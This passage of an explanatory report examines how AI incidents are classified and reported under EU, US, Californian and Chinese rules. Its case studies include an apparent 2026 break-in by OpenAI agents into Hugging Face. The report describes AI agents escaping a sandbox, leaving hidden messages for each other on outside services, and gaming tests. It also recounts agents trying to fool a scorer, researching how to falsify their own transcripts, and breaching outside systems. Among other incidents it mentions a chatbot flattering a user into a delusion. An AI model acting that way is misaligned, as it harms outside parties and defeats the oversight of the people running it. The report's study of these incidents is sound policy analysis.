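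The next day the leaders of President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on AI, declared that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, and called this "not optional". ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI.) But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) point out in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. It also didn't define an incident. Its wording could cover a chatbot that reinforces a delusion, although the officials were mainly concerned with national security and government systems.

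The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, giving it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, is to build a system through which AI companies warn the government of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's CVE policy, by contrast, excludes jailbreaks. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, so for now companies' duty to report rests on a political demand and on an accord that AI companies signed in September, which Trump has called "morally binding".

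On 16 October the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) published more precise definitions in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The practices are voluntary and mainly address organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They introduce the term "control incident" for cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator imposed. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

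The agencies class an event as a control incident if the AI system is its source, and as a cybersecurity incident if a system or its data is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers. The visa applications were apparently only a control incident, since the model used a form open to everyone.

When an attacker's instructions caused an agent's actions, the agencies don't treat those actions as the primary cause of a control incident. This rule works quite well for the AIXBT theft, because investigators could notify the right people before settling whether the instructions arrived through the dashboard or through social media posts. An attacker gave the instructions in either case, so the theft was a cybersecurity incident and not a control incident.

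Brooks's delusion is neither, because nobody compromised ChatGPT and flattering a user doesn't normally breach a limit on an agent's task or a means of human oversight. The agencies' other definition, taken from existing US law, is wider than most people would expect, because it counts violations of "acceptable use policies" as cybersecurity incidents. It could cover a user generating forbidden content, but it doesn't cover a chatbot harming a user during ordinary use.

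A broader federal approach may follow. NIST's bulletin *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2 November 2026) announced a workshop report that covers both attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST plans to update its guidelines on responding to cybersecurity incidents and may develop new resources for model developers. Under such a scheme, a delusion could at least count as a malfunction, though that would depend on what the chatbot was supposed to do, which is often disputed.

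### Content and network incidents in China

China's national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, cover some content incidents as well as network incidents. Operators of critical infrastructure must report the more serious incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. An incident's severity grade depends on outages, leaked data, financial losses and how widely illegal or harmful information spreads through a compromised website. The same scheme therefore covers both a data leak and an attack that replaces a news site's front page with banned content. The Nanjing fraud would probably be far too small to require a report.

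A chatbot's own replies fall under different rules. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities, but set no deadline in hours. They also forbid generative AI from endangering people's physical or mental health, so a regulator could perhaps treat replies that feed a delusion as illegal content.

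In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed further rules for chatbots that imitate a human personality. The draft would require a member of staff to take over the conversation and notify a guardian or emergency contact if a user clearly spoke of suicide. This would alert someone who could help the same day, which the reports to regulators are not designed to do.

### The delusion case under each regime

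Brooks lives in Canada, and his delusion ended before most of these duties applied. The table therefore assumes that the same events happen to a user in the relevant jurisdiction, under the rules as they stood in early December 2026, or from a later date where the table gives one. It also assumes that the chatbot's developer is large enough for the frontier laws to apply and has signed the EU's Code. The fourth column covers a case in which the user dies by suicide after the chatbot has reinforced the delusion.

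| Regime | Trigger | Deadline without a death | Deadline with a death | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk system | None, since a general chatbot is not high-risk | None | AI Office or national authority |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incident with one of the most capable models | Without undue delay, if the illness is serious | Without undue delay | AI Office |
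| Code of Practice (voluntary) | As for Article 55 | 15 days, if the illness is serious | 10 days | AI Office |
| NIS2, Cyber Resilience Act, GDPR | Compromised services, products or personal data | None | None | Security or data protection authorities |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | None | Probably none | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Much the same as in California | None | Probably none | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
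| California SB 243, reports from July 2027 | Referrals to a crisis service | Yearly total, if the chatbot made a referral | The same, with no separate report of the death | Office of Suicide Prevention |
| US stock exchange rules | Cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | None | None | Investors |
| White House demand | "Incidents", undefined | Immediately, if a delusion counts | Immediately, if the death counts | Federal government, the people affected and the public |
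| NIST, NSA and CISA practices (voluntary) | Control incident or near miss | None | None | Federal agencies |
| China's generative AI measures | Illegal content | No fixed number of days, if the replies are illegal | The same | Relevant authorities |

In the EU, a death shortens the Code's deadline by five days and, more importantly, settles that the harm was serious. The developer could still dispute causation, but a likely link would be enough to require a report. In California, the death changes little. SB 53 is about catastrophic risks from frontier models, so a court might well find that "loss of control" does not cover a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's wishes. A lawyer might still argue that it does, because the law does not define the term in detail.

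Under most of these rules, the deadline runs from when the company discovers the incident or becomes aware of it, so a short deadline doesn't guarantee a prompt report. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, a model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, more than two months after the tip. A 15-day limit counted from detection would have allowed nearly all of that delay.

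In a case of delusion, it may be unclear when the company became aware. If an e-mail to customer support like the one Brooks sent is enough, the 15 days would start on the day it arrives, and companies would need support staff who can recognise a serious incident among complaints about passwords and bills. If a safety team must first have reviewed the case, a company could delay the deadline by not forwarding the e-mail. The AI Act also lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected breach of its rules, so a European user in Brooks's position could bring the case to a regulator's attention even if the company never filed a report.

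## What kind of incident is it when an AI agent breaks into a computer system?

The Hugging Face break-in began during a test of AI agents' hacking skills. OpenAI was running the agents through ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether an AI model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and others on a more capable research model that OpenAI used only internally. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had also confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents escaped the sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

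### From the first signs to the disclosure

Warning signs had appeared two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the service that supplied their software packages, and some agents reached the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator-level control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service and made it unavailable.

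OpenAI then responded as a security team normally would to a breach. It took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the known ways in, and it reported the vulnerability to the vendor on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day, agents had built a new message board by a different method, and they soon got back onto the internet through another flaw.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents got into Hugging Face's servers by using flaws in its systems and login credentials that people had left exposed online. They obtained internal credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

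Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. By then it had reported the attack to law enforcement and knew that an AI agent system had carried it out, but not which model the system used or who was running it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July and told Hugging Face the next day, nine days after the main attack began. It informed the public on 21 July.

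### What the agents wanted

In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been trying to get test solutions from Hugging Face's database. By this account, the models were cheating in a fairly simple way.

Investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible, because the vulnerability they were supposed to use did not allow a break-in.

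To pass, each agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken in. Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that the scoring program would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained improperly, so they looked for ways to fool it. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, the scorer never made this check, so the agents could have cheated successfully with what they already had.

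The agents' motive affects the remedy. If they had wanted only answers, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by keeping answer keys out of their reach. But they were reacting to impossible tasks and a mistaken idea of how their work would be graded, so OpenAI also has to examine how it builds tests and what its training rewards. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined in anyway.

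METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts to review, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Around 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully falsified. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or the company's response. Still, METR was the only outside organisation with access to the agents' reasoning.

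### A breach for one company, a behaviour failure for another

Hugging Face and OpenAI needed different facts about the breach. Hugging Face had to find out what the intruder had reached and which credentials to replace. OpenAI had to find out why hundreds of its agents had gone far beyond their instructions and joined an attack. OpenAI's technical report therefore has separate chapters on the lessons for security and for alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. A machine-written explanation in the OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) combines the two issues in one sentence, which says that an AI system's malfunction led directly to a cyberattack.

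OpenAI was also a victim, because its agents had taken over parts of its own research network. Some security specialists consider the whole event an ordinary failure by OpenAI to secure a dangerous test. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* quotes one, Jake Williams, who argued that a model able to do all this "was not fully contained in a sandbox". A better sandbox would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents tried to do, so the criticism is fair, but it doesn't explain why the agents kept trying to get out.

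Security teams usually assume an attacker is human and use the attacker's motives to guess what comes next. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf noticed that an AI intruder was browsing cybersecurity datasets and ignoring anything a human thief could sell. Criminal law has a similar difficulty, because the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that an attacker intentionally gained unauthorised access (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). When an agent acts by itself, prosecutors may not find anyone who had that intention.

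The rules for AI incidents are mostly written for cases where the company investigating a harmful system also operates it or sells it to the person harmed. Hugging Face was not OpenAI's customer in this test and did not operate the agents. It had a log of more than 17,000 events on its servers but no record of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI had the reasoning but needed Hugging Face's help to establish what the agents had done on those servers.

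### Other break-ins and near break-ins

Several other agents entered or used outside systems in 2026:

- An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering this and then e-mailed a general public inbox. It has since apologised.
- Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.
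- An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews.
- Independent security researchers say that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, in May and looked for a way to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI has since stated, as Euractiv reports, that the agents used the registry for harmless tasks and public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim.
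- OpenAI agents occupied a dormant German-language wiki for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, many of them messages to one another, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

In the Medicare, Gemini and Anthropic cases, as in the Hugging Face break-in, an outside organisation had to deal with unauthorised access and a developer had to explain why its model behaved that way. The wiki is a milder example, because the agents took over somebody else's site but stole nothing. Whether there was a breach at RubyGems is disputed. OpenAI says its agents used a public service roughly as anyone could, while the researchers say the agents attempted an attack.

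Anthropic's 20 visa applications are a borderline case in this group, because the model used a public form and compromised no system. State Department staff still had to deal with incomplete applications that no traveller had made, so even this behaviour failure affected outsiders.

### California's answer

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. When the San Francisco news site Mission Local later asked the office about this, a spokesperson replied that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

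That reply treats the event as a cybersecurity incident, although the part of SB 53 most likely to apply concerns a model's behaviour. Three of the law's four kinds of critical safety incident require harm on a scale that did not occur here. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through its conditions in July:

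- Did the models use deception against OpenAI? Arnold and Llerena thought this possible but uncertain, since public accounts did not reveal whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing.
- Did it happen outside a test designed to provoke such deception? Arguably yes, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skills and had not planned an attack on a real company.
- Did it show a materially higher risk of catastrophe? They considered this the hardest condition to meet, given the limited financial damage and the absence of injuries.

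METR published its findings 16 days after Snow's statement, so officials had reached their view before the most relevant evidence was public. The findings considerably strengthen the case for deception, because they show that the agents had researched how to alter, falsify and delete their own transcripts. A lawyer could still argue that the agents were not trying to escape OpenAI's oversight, since their target was mainly a scoring program. It is also still unclear whether the condition about catastrophic risk was met.

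Arnold and Llerena criticise the law for this reason. It often takes an investigation to establish whether a model deceived its developer, so a state that waits for proof of deception before requiring a report may never receive the facts it needs. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

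Although the attack fell below California's threshold for a mandatory incident report, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and the state sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that inadequate safeguards made the attack foreseeable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026).

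### What the EU received

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests may have been part of a wider round, since MLex (2026) reported in September that the Commission had written to more than 30 AI companies.

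The notice and the requests do not settle how EU law classifies the event. A company can notify the Office as a precaution, and the Office can ask about safety measures without first deciding that a serious incident occurred. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the matter as an investigation that raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing.

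A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the RubyGems case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the German wiki case. TNW reports that the Commission confirmed receiving an incident report from OpenAI, while Euractiv wrote on 18 September that the company had not reported the case. The Commission would not say when the report arrived, so it is unclear whether OpenAI sent it promptly.

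Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report narrowly, because the attack on Hugging Face appears to be the most serious of its known incidents. OpenAI also called that attack a "cyber incident" within two days of detecting suspicious activity, but described the wiki takeover as misalignment, months after it happened. Severity alone could explain the difference, since the wiki had little to steal. TNW notes that there is no obvious reporting deadline when a model behaves in unintended ways without concrete consequences.

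### Does the AI Act cover an unreleased model?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, Küsters concludes that the break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules because the test was internal and, by his account, the model was unreleased. Developers run their most demanding tests before release, so this reading would exempt them from reporting when the least is known about a model.

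The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, replies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe and that its provider therefore had to report serious incidents. This is probably the simplest way to bring the case under the Act. The argument is weakened by OpenAI's account that the internal research model carried out most of the break-in, and it would not cover a future break-in by unreleased models alone.

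A broader argument depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Commission told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model might count, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, objected that this does not give companies legal certainty. The exemption also expressly excludes testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI did not intend such a test, but its agents acted on real systems. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute argues that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" when that happens.

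### Is a breach enough to make an incident serious?

Even if the Act covers the models, the break-in must also be a "serious incident", and the Act's definition lists only outcomes such as death, serious harm to property and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in, and the disruption was not irreversible, since the company closed the security holes and rebuilt the affected machines. The stolen code and the cost of the response might count as harm to property, but it would be hard to show from what the companies have published that this harm was serious.

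Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch nevertheless conclude that the break-in was reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. These positions are compatible if the duty to report comes from something other than the definition alone. The Commission provides such a basis in its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, which count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

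The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the AI Office is likely to read the law, and a company that ignores them risks a dispute with the body that can fine it. However, they can't add an outcome to the list that legislators adopted, and a court could side with a company that refused to report. On the wording alone, the narrow reading seems stronger if the list is treated as complete.

For OpenAI, the voluntary Code of Practice may matter more. TNW describes the company as a full signatory, so the Code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches applies to it. Whether a break-in is reported could therefore depend on whether the developer has signed the Code.

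GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* identifies a further gap in EU rules, which don't require an independent investigation even when a developer reports an incident, or oblige developers to share the lessons with one another. METR's investigators could correct the first account of the agents' motive only because OpenAI gave them access.

### What a single label would leave out

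OpenAI's response in early July is the best available evidence of what happens when a company treats such an event only as a breach. Staff repaired the vulnerability and restarted the tests, but leaders of the incident response did not grasp the importance of the message board. The research model had already trained while agents could use such a board and reach the internet, and its agents built another board within a day of the restart. Küsters concludes that repairing one vulnerability is not enough if the system finds another way to the same behaviour.

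Treating the break-in only as misbehaviour would have caused different problems. The vendor needed to know about the vulnerability, and Hugging Face needed to know which credentials the agents had used. OpenAI also found that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and the operators of those services needed a warning whatever led the models to act this way.

| Case | Missing if filed only as a breach | Missing if filed only as model behaviour |
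|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | The agents' motive and the similar behaviour since May | The data and credentials they reached, and the flaws they used |
| Medicare portal | The reason an agent entered a government system | The need to warn the portal's operator early |
| Anthropic and Gemini tests | The similarity between models from different developers | The organisations that had to check their systems |
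| RubyGems | Possibly the whole event, if the agents exploited nothing | The alleged attempt to exploit a flaw |
| German wiki | The agents' use of an outside site to communicate | The takeover of somebody else's site |
| Visa applications | The whole event, since the model compromised no system | Very little |

The Medicare case shows how the label can affect when an incident is reported. Finding out why a model misbehaved can take months, but the owner of a breached system needs to know about the breach quickly. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

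A behaviour category can also give an earlier warning. Hoefer explains that the US agencies' term "control incident" applies even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The unauthorised internet access in May and the takeover of the package service in June would probably have qualified, weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face and the company had a breach to report.

### Is the victim's breach report enough?

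One objection is that break-ins by agents need no special treatment, because the victim will report them like any other breach. Hugging Face's disclosure is good evidence for this view. Hugging Face published it three days before OpenAI detected the activity that led OpenAI to discover the attack. The company described how the intruder got in, advised users to replace their access tokens and warned other platforms to prepare for attacks by AI agents. Readers could act on all of this without knowing whose agents had carried out the attack.

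But Hugging Face could not explain in its disclosure where the attack had come from. It suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an openly available model without any, and concluded that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy". The agents belonged to a leading AI company, which had turned off the safeguards itself for a test and then lost control of the test. A reader of the disclosure would reasonably have assumed that the attackers were criminals with a new tool.

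Better forensic work at Hugging Face could hardly have filled this gap. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Arnold and Llerena would also ask whether the developer had seen similar incidents before. It turned out that OpenAI had, since May. Only the developer holds the records needed to answer these questions, and a duty on the victim does not cover those records.

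The objection also depends on the victim noticing the incident. Hugging Face had its own AI-assisted detection and specialists who could analyse thousands of events within hours, but the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. Nobody was looking after the German wiki, and outside researchers found that agents had been using it for two months.

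## What is lost when the categories are blurred, or kept too far apart?

The Hugging Face break-in needed both a security response and an explanation of the agents' behaviour. Allan Brooks's delusion and the AIXBT theft are simpler, so they show more clearly what goes wrong when a report enters the wrong process. Suppose a company handled the delusion as a security incident and the theft as a behaviour problem. Both misfilings are hypothetical, although parts of the first resemble what happened to Brooks.

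### The delusion in a security process

A security team would start by asking who attacked what. Pustozerova and colleagues note that security reporting outside AI assumes a malicious actor who exploits a vulnerability and harms the system's operator. OpenAI, the operator here, lost no data, and its service kept running. The team would record Brooks as the person reporting a problem rather than as its victim. He would lose the chance of someone asking whether he is safe or telling him plainly that his discoveries aren't real.

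The team would then ask him to keep the matter private until it had a fix. His delusion lasted about three weeks, so even a month's silence would outlast a case like his. Other users in the same state, and relatives trying to understand what was happening to them, would miss a warning.

Next, investigators would look for an attacker. They might check whether a stranger had logged in to the account, planted instructions in a document or tampered with ChatGPT's memory, but would find nothing. The only person who had typed anything unusual was Brooks. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that the line between attack and ordinary use is blurry, because people also give AI systems hostile inputs out of curiosity or for fun. An investigator looking for manipulation could easily decide that Brooks had talked the chatbot into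 flattering him. That would damage his credibility and leave OpenAI's developers without the explanation they most need, of how their training produced the flattery.

The severity score would be zero, because nobody had compromised the system or its data. The report would wait behind ordinary software bugs, leaving users still in such conversations at risk.

The last step is to close the ticket after a patch. OpenAI finished withdrawing its sycophantic update at the end of April 2025, and Brooks's conversation began on 6 May, according to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026). A team with an open ticket about flattery would have closed it about a week before he asked about pi, and might then have marked his report as a duplicate of a fixed problem. OpenAI would have lost evidence that the fix was not enough, which might have helped protect later users.

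A security process would also have had some advantages for Brooks, because a good security team acknowledges a report, gives it a number and saves the logs. His report would have been a poor fit for a security ticket, but filing one might still have helped him more than OpenAI's support staff did.

### The theft in a behaviour process

A behaviour team would want to warn the public quickly and publish the full exchange, which makes sense when the harm is a delusion. The AIXBT exchange, however, includes the two prompts and the place where the attacker entered them, which was the dashboard if the maintainer, 0rxbt, was right. In that case, publishing the exchange before 0rxbt had closed the dashboard would put the wallet's owner at risk of a second theft.

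Early details can also be wrong. On the day of the theft, The Block suggested that the attacker had coaxed the agent through social media posts. Operators of similar agents who relied on that report would have tested how their agents respond to strangers, and might not have checked who could log in to their dashboards.

The behaviour team would then ask how often the agent sends money to strangers in ordinary use. It would find that this hardly ever happens and might rate the fault as minor. Qi and colleagues explain why such rates mislead when there is an attacker: a failure that happens by accident one time in a million can happen every time if somebody controls the conditions. To take invented numbers, suppose that one message in a million triggers a wrongful transfer and that an agent reads 1,000 messages a day. The average wait for an accident would be:

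1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 days

That is nearly three years, but an attacker who knows the right message can send it today.

A team that relied on the low rate would also have little reason to look for the same weakness elsewhere. Protos reported that 0rxbt said the theft was "not a widespread vulnerability". Other operators would have to rely on this claim, because nobody in this process would be responsible for checking it.

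Finally, the developer would retrain the agent to refuse large transfers to strangers. The retraining would not stop an intruder who could still reach the dashboard and perhaps send the money without the agent. The wallet's owner would pay for it and remain exposed. It might also make the agent worse for users, since Qi and colleagues report that training models to resist attacks can reduce their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

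A limit on automatic transfers would have reduced the loss whether a stranger fooled the agent or an intruder gave it orders, provided the intruder couldn't lift the limit from the dashboard. The agent itself later called the theft a "hard-learned lesson about automating high-value txns" (transactions). 0rxbt responded by dealing with access, so AIXBT is not a real example of retraining in place of access control.

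### Four losses and the evidence for them

A misfiled report can lead to the wrong remedy, go to the wrong recipient, misplace blame and distort trend figures. Some of these problems are much better documented than others.

The best-documented problem is that reports go to the **wrong recipient**. Brooks sent OpenAI's support staff descriptions of his psychological harm and excerpts from the conversation. According to Steven Adler's analysis, which Nolan reports, they did not escalate the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. Other complaints went to the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* reports seven alleging that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia, including one from a mother who said ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. The commission can investigate a company, but a complaint to it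 doesn't automatically reach anyone who can change the model.

Mislabelling an incident can lead to the wrong remedy. The closest real example is OpenAI's response in early July 2026, when staff repaired a vulnerability but left the agents' behaviour unexplained. This is a single case, and time pressure may have mattered as much as the label.

There is little research on whether labelling an incident wrongly leads to the wrong repair. The studies of labelling errors and of agreement between reviewers did not follow incidents to find out. A study could test this by giving copies of the same reports to security and behaviour teams at random, and having independent engineers judge whether each proposed repair would prevent a repetition. Comparing the outcomes of correctly and wrongly filed reports would not be a fair enough test, because the reports that people misfile are probably the harder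 ones.

Existing records contain examples of misplaced blame, though their consequences are unclear. An April 2025 copy of the AI Incident Database's AIXBT entry lists 0rxbt as the system's developer and "0xhungusman", apparently the alleged attacker, as its deployer. A deployer is normally the person or company that puts a system into use, so a reader could mistake the alleged attacker for the agent's operator.

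A company can also put all the blame on an attacker when its own design contributed. Rabbit, which makes an AI assistant device, said that a hack of its systems was not caused by a breach of its security, and blamed an employee who had leaked access keys to hacktivists. 404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* criticised the company for blaming everything except its own security practices. A company can design its systems to limit the damage a leaked key can do.

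Companies may have a legal reason to describe an event as an attack or as misuse. Qi and colleagues suggest, with caveats, that a US company could be liable for harm from its model if it built no safeguards. If it followed best practice and users got around the safeguards, a court might find that the company had not caused the harm.

In delusion cases, the blame can fall on the user, as in the AI Incident Database's label "overreliance and unsafe use". But PolitiFact reports that OpenAI's data showed some users appeared to be forming emotional connections with its more human-like chatbot. OpenAI collected these data before the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose family later sued the company. If a developer knows that its design encourages attachment, "overreliance" is at best a partial explanation.

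Labelling errors in the incident databases are well documented. Nobody has shown that such errors led a government or company to the wrong priorities, but they could do so by making trend figures misleading. Suppose a company receives 1,000 reports of behaviour harm from its chatbot each year, and its staff start closing 300 of them as invalid vulnerability reports. Its published total would fall by 30%, to 700, even though the chatbot was just as harmful as before.

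The known cases of delusion are a poor guide to how common it is. In October 2025 Nolan cited an estimate of at least 17 reported cases of people who fell into delusional spirals after long conversations with chatbots. OpenAI's estimate from the same month implies that hundreds of thousands of users a week show possible symptoms, but a regulator who saw only the reported cases would probably conclude that the problem was tiny.

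### The case for managing both together

These losses come from putting a report in the wrong category, but too strict a boundary between categories can also do harm. Qi and colleagues want anyone who manages AI risks to consider safety and security together, though they don't propose merging the two.

The main argument is that one kind of failure often leads to the other. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, which is safety work. A determined attacker then looks for a wording that gets past the refusals, so somebody also has to protect that safeguard. A company that tests only plain requests will think its model is safer than it is. One that cares only about determined attackers may reject a cheap safeguard because those attackers can beat it, even if it would prevent many accidents.

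Medical devices are an example of a gap between safety and security. US manufacturers had to manage safety risks, but for years they could do so without considering whether somebody could hack the device. The Food and Drug Administration issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2014, and in 2022 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to address it.

Qi and colleagues see a similar imbalance in AI. They found 299 matches for "safety" and five for "security" in Meta's technical report on its Llama 2 models, and none of the five was about the security of AI. This count is suggestive but crude, because a report can discuss attacks under other names, such as "jailbreak" or "red teaming".

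Funding can follow the same boundary. The US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems excludes research on securing them against adversaries, while a separate defence programme funds work on protecting against attacks. A researcher studying a fault that occurs both by accident and under attack may have to leave out half of the topic.

If the categories are kept too far apart, an incident report could be left with no team to handle it. Suppose a researcher discovers that hidden text on a web page can make a chatbot confirm its user's delusions, but nobody has yet fallen ill. A security team might decline the report because the result is only bad content, and a model behaviour team might decline it because an attacker has to plant the text. The EU AI Act might not help, because its reporting duty starts only once harm has occurred. The weakness could stay unreported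 until someone was seriously hurt.

This example is invented but plausible, since many vendors' policies exclude jailbreaks and false output from their security programmes. Chris Sestito, who heads HiddenLayer, warned in Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) that overly rigid definitions could backfire. HiddenLayer sells AI security products, so it would benefit from a broad view of security.

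### The case for keeping them distinct

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written at the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) separates safety from security by who needs protecting from whom, as Qi and colleagues do. But Khlaaf worries about a different mistake, arguing that AI developers borrow security methods without noticing what those methods are for.

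Threat modelling, for example, focuses on what outsiders could do to a system, so it can easily miss harm that the system causes while working as designed. CVSS and DREAD, a similar method, score the severity or likelihood of vulnerabilities, and Khlaaf cites research criticising such scores as subjective. A high score for a chatbot's security therefore does not show whether it will reinforce a delusion in a user like Brooks.

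Khlaaf also objects to treating a system as safe because it does what its developers intended. In safety engineering, the intended function can itself be dangerous. A chatbot designed to please people might work as intended and still harm some of them. A process that checks a model only against its developer's description, as Coordinated Flaw Disclosure does, could miss this kind of harm.

Using security terms for AI work can also give false assurance. In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI companies often use the term to mean probing a model for harmful answers and then retraining it. A customer who reads that a chatbot has passed "red teaming" may believe the company has practised dealing with an attack, when it has only tested some of the chatbot's replies.

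Khlaaf proposes replacing security methods with an approach that starts from an "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system should work properly. Engineers use this idea for self-driving cars, because a car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on a city street in snow. For a chatbot, the description might cover who uses it, for what purpose and, in Brooks's case, for how long. A developer that had tested only short conversations would then have no basis for calling a three-week conversation safe.

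Khlaaf accepts that an attack can count as one type of hazard within a wider safety assessment, so security work can feed into safety work. This puts Khlaaf's position quite close to that of Qi and colleagues. Qi and colleagues fear that people who use one word for safety and security will forget one of them, while Khlaaf fears that people will apply the methods of one to the other. Both fears support keeping separate names and methods, but neither justifies rejecting a report because it was sent to the wrong place.

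A broad meaning of "safety" also causes problems. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has spread to less severe harms and to new kinds of harm. If "safety" covers everything from a rude answer to a death, a count of safety incidents will be hard to interpret.

### The UK's AI Security Institute

On 14 February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute tests advanced AI models, and critics feared that the new name would change which harms it studied.

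The UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* lists the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It announced a new team on criminal misuse and said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

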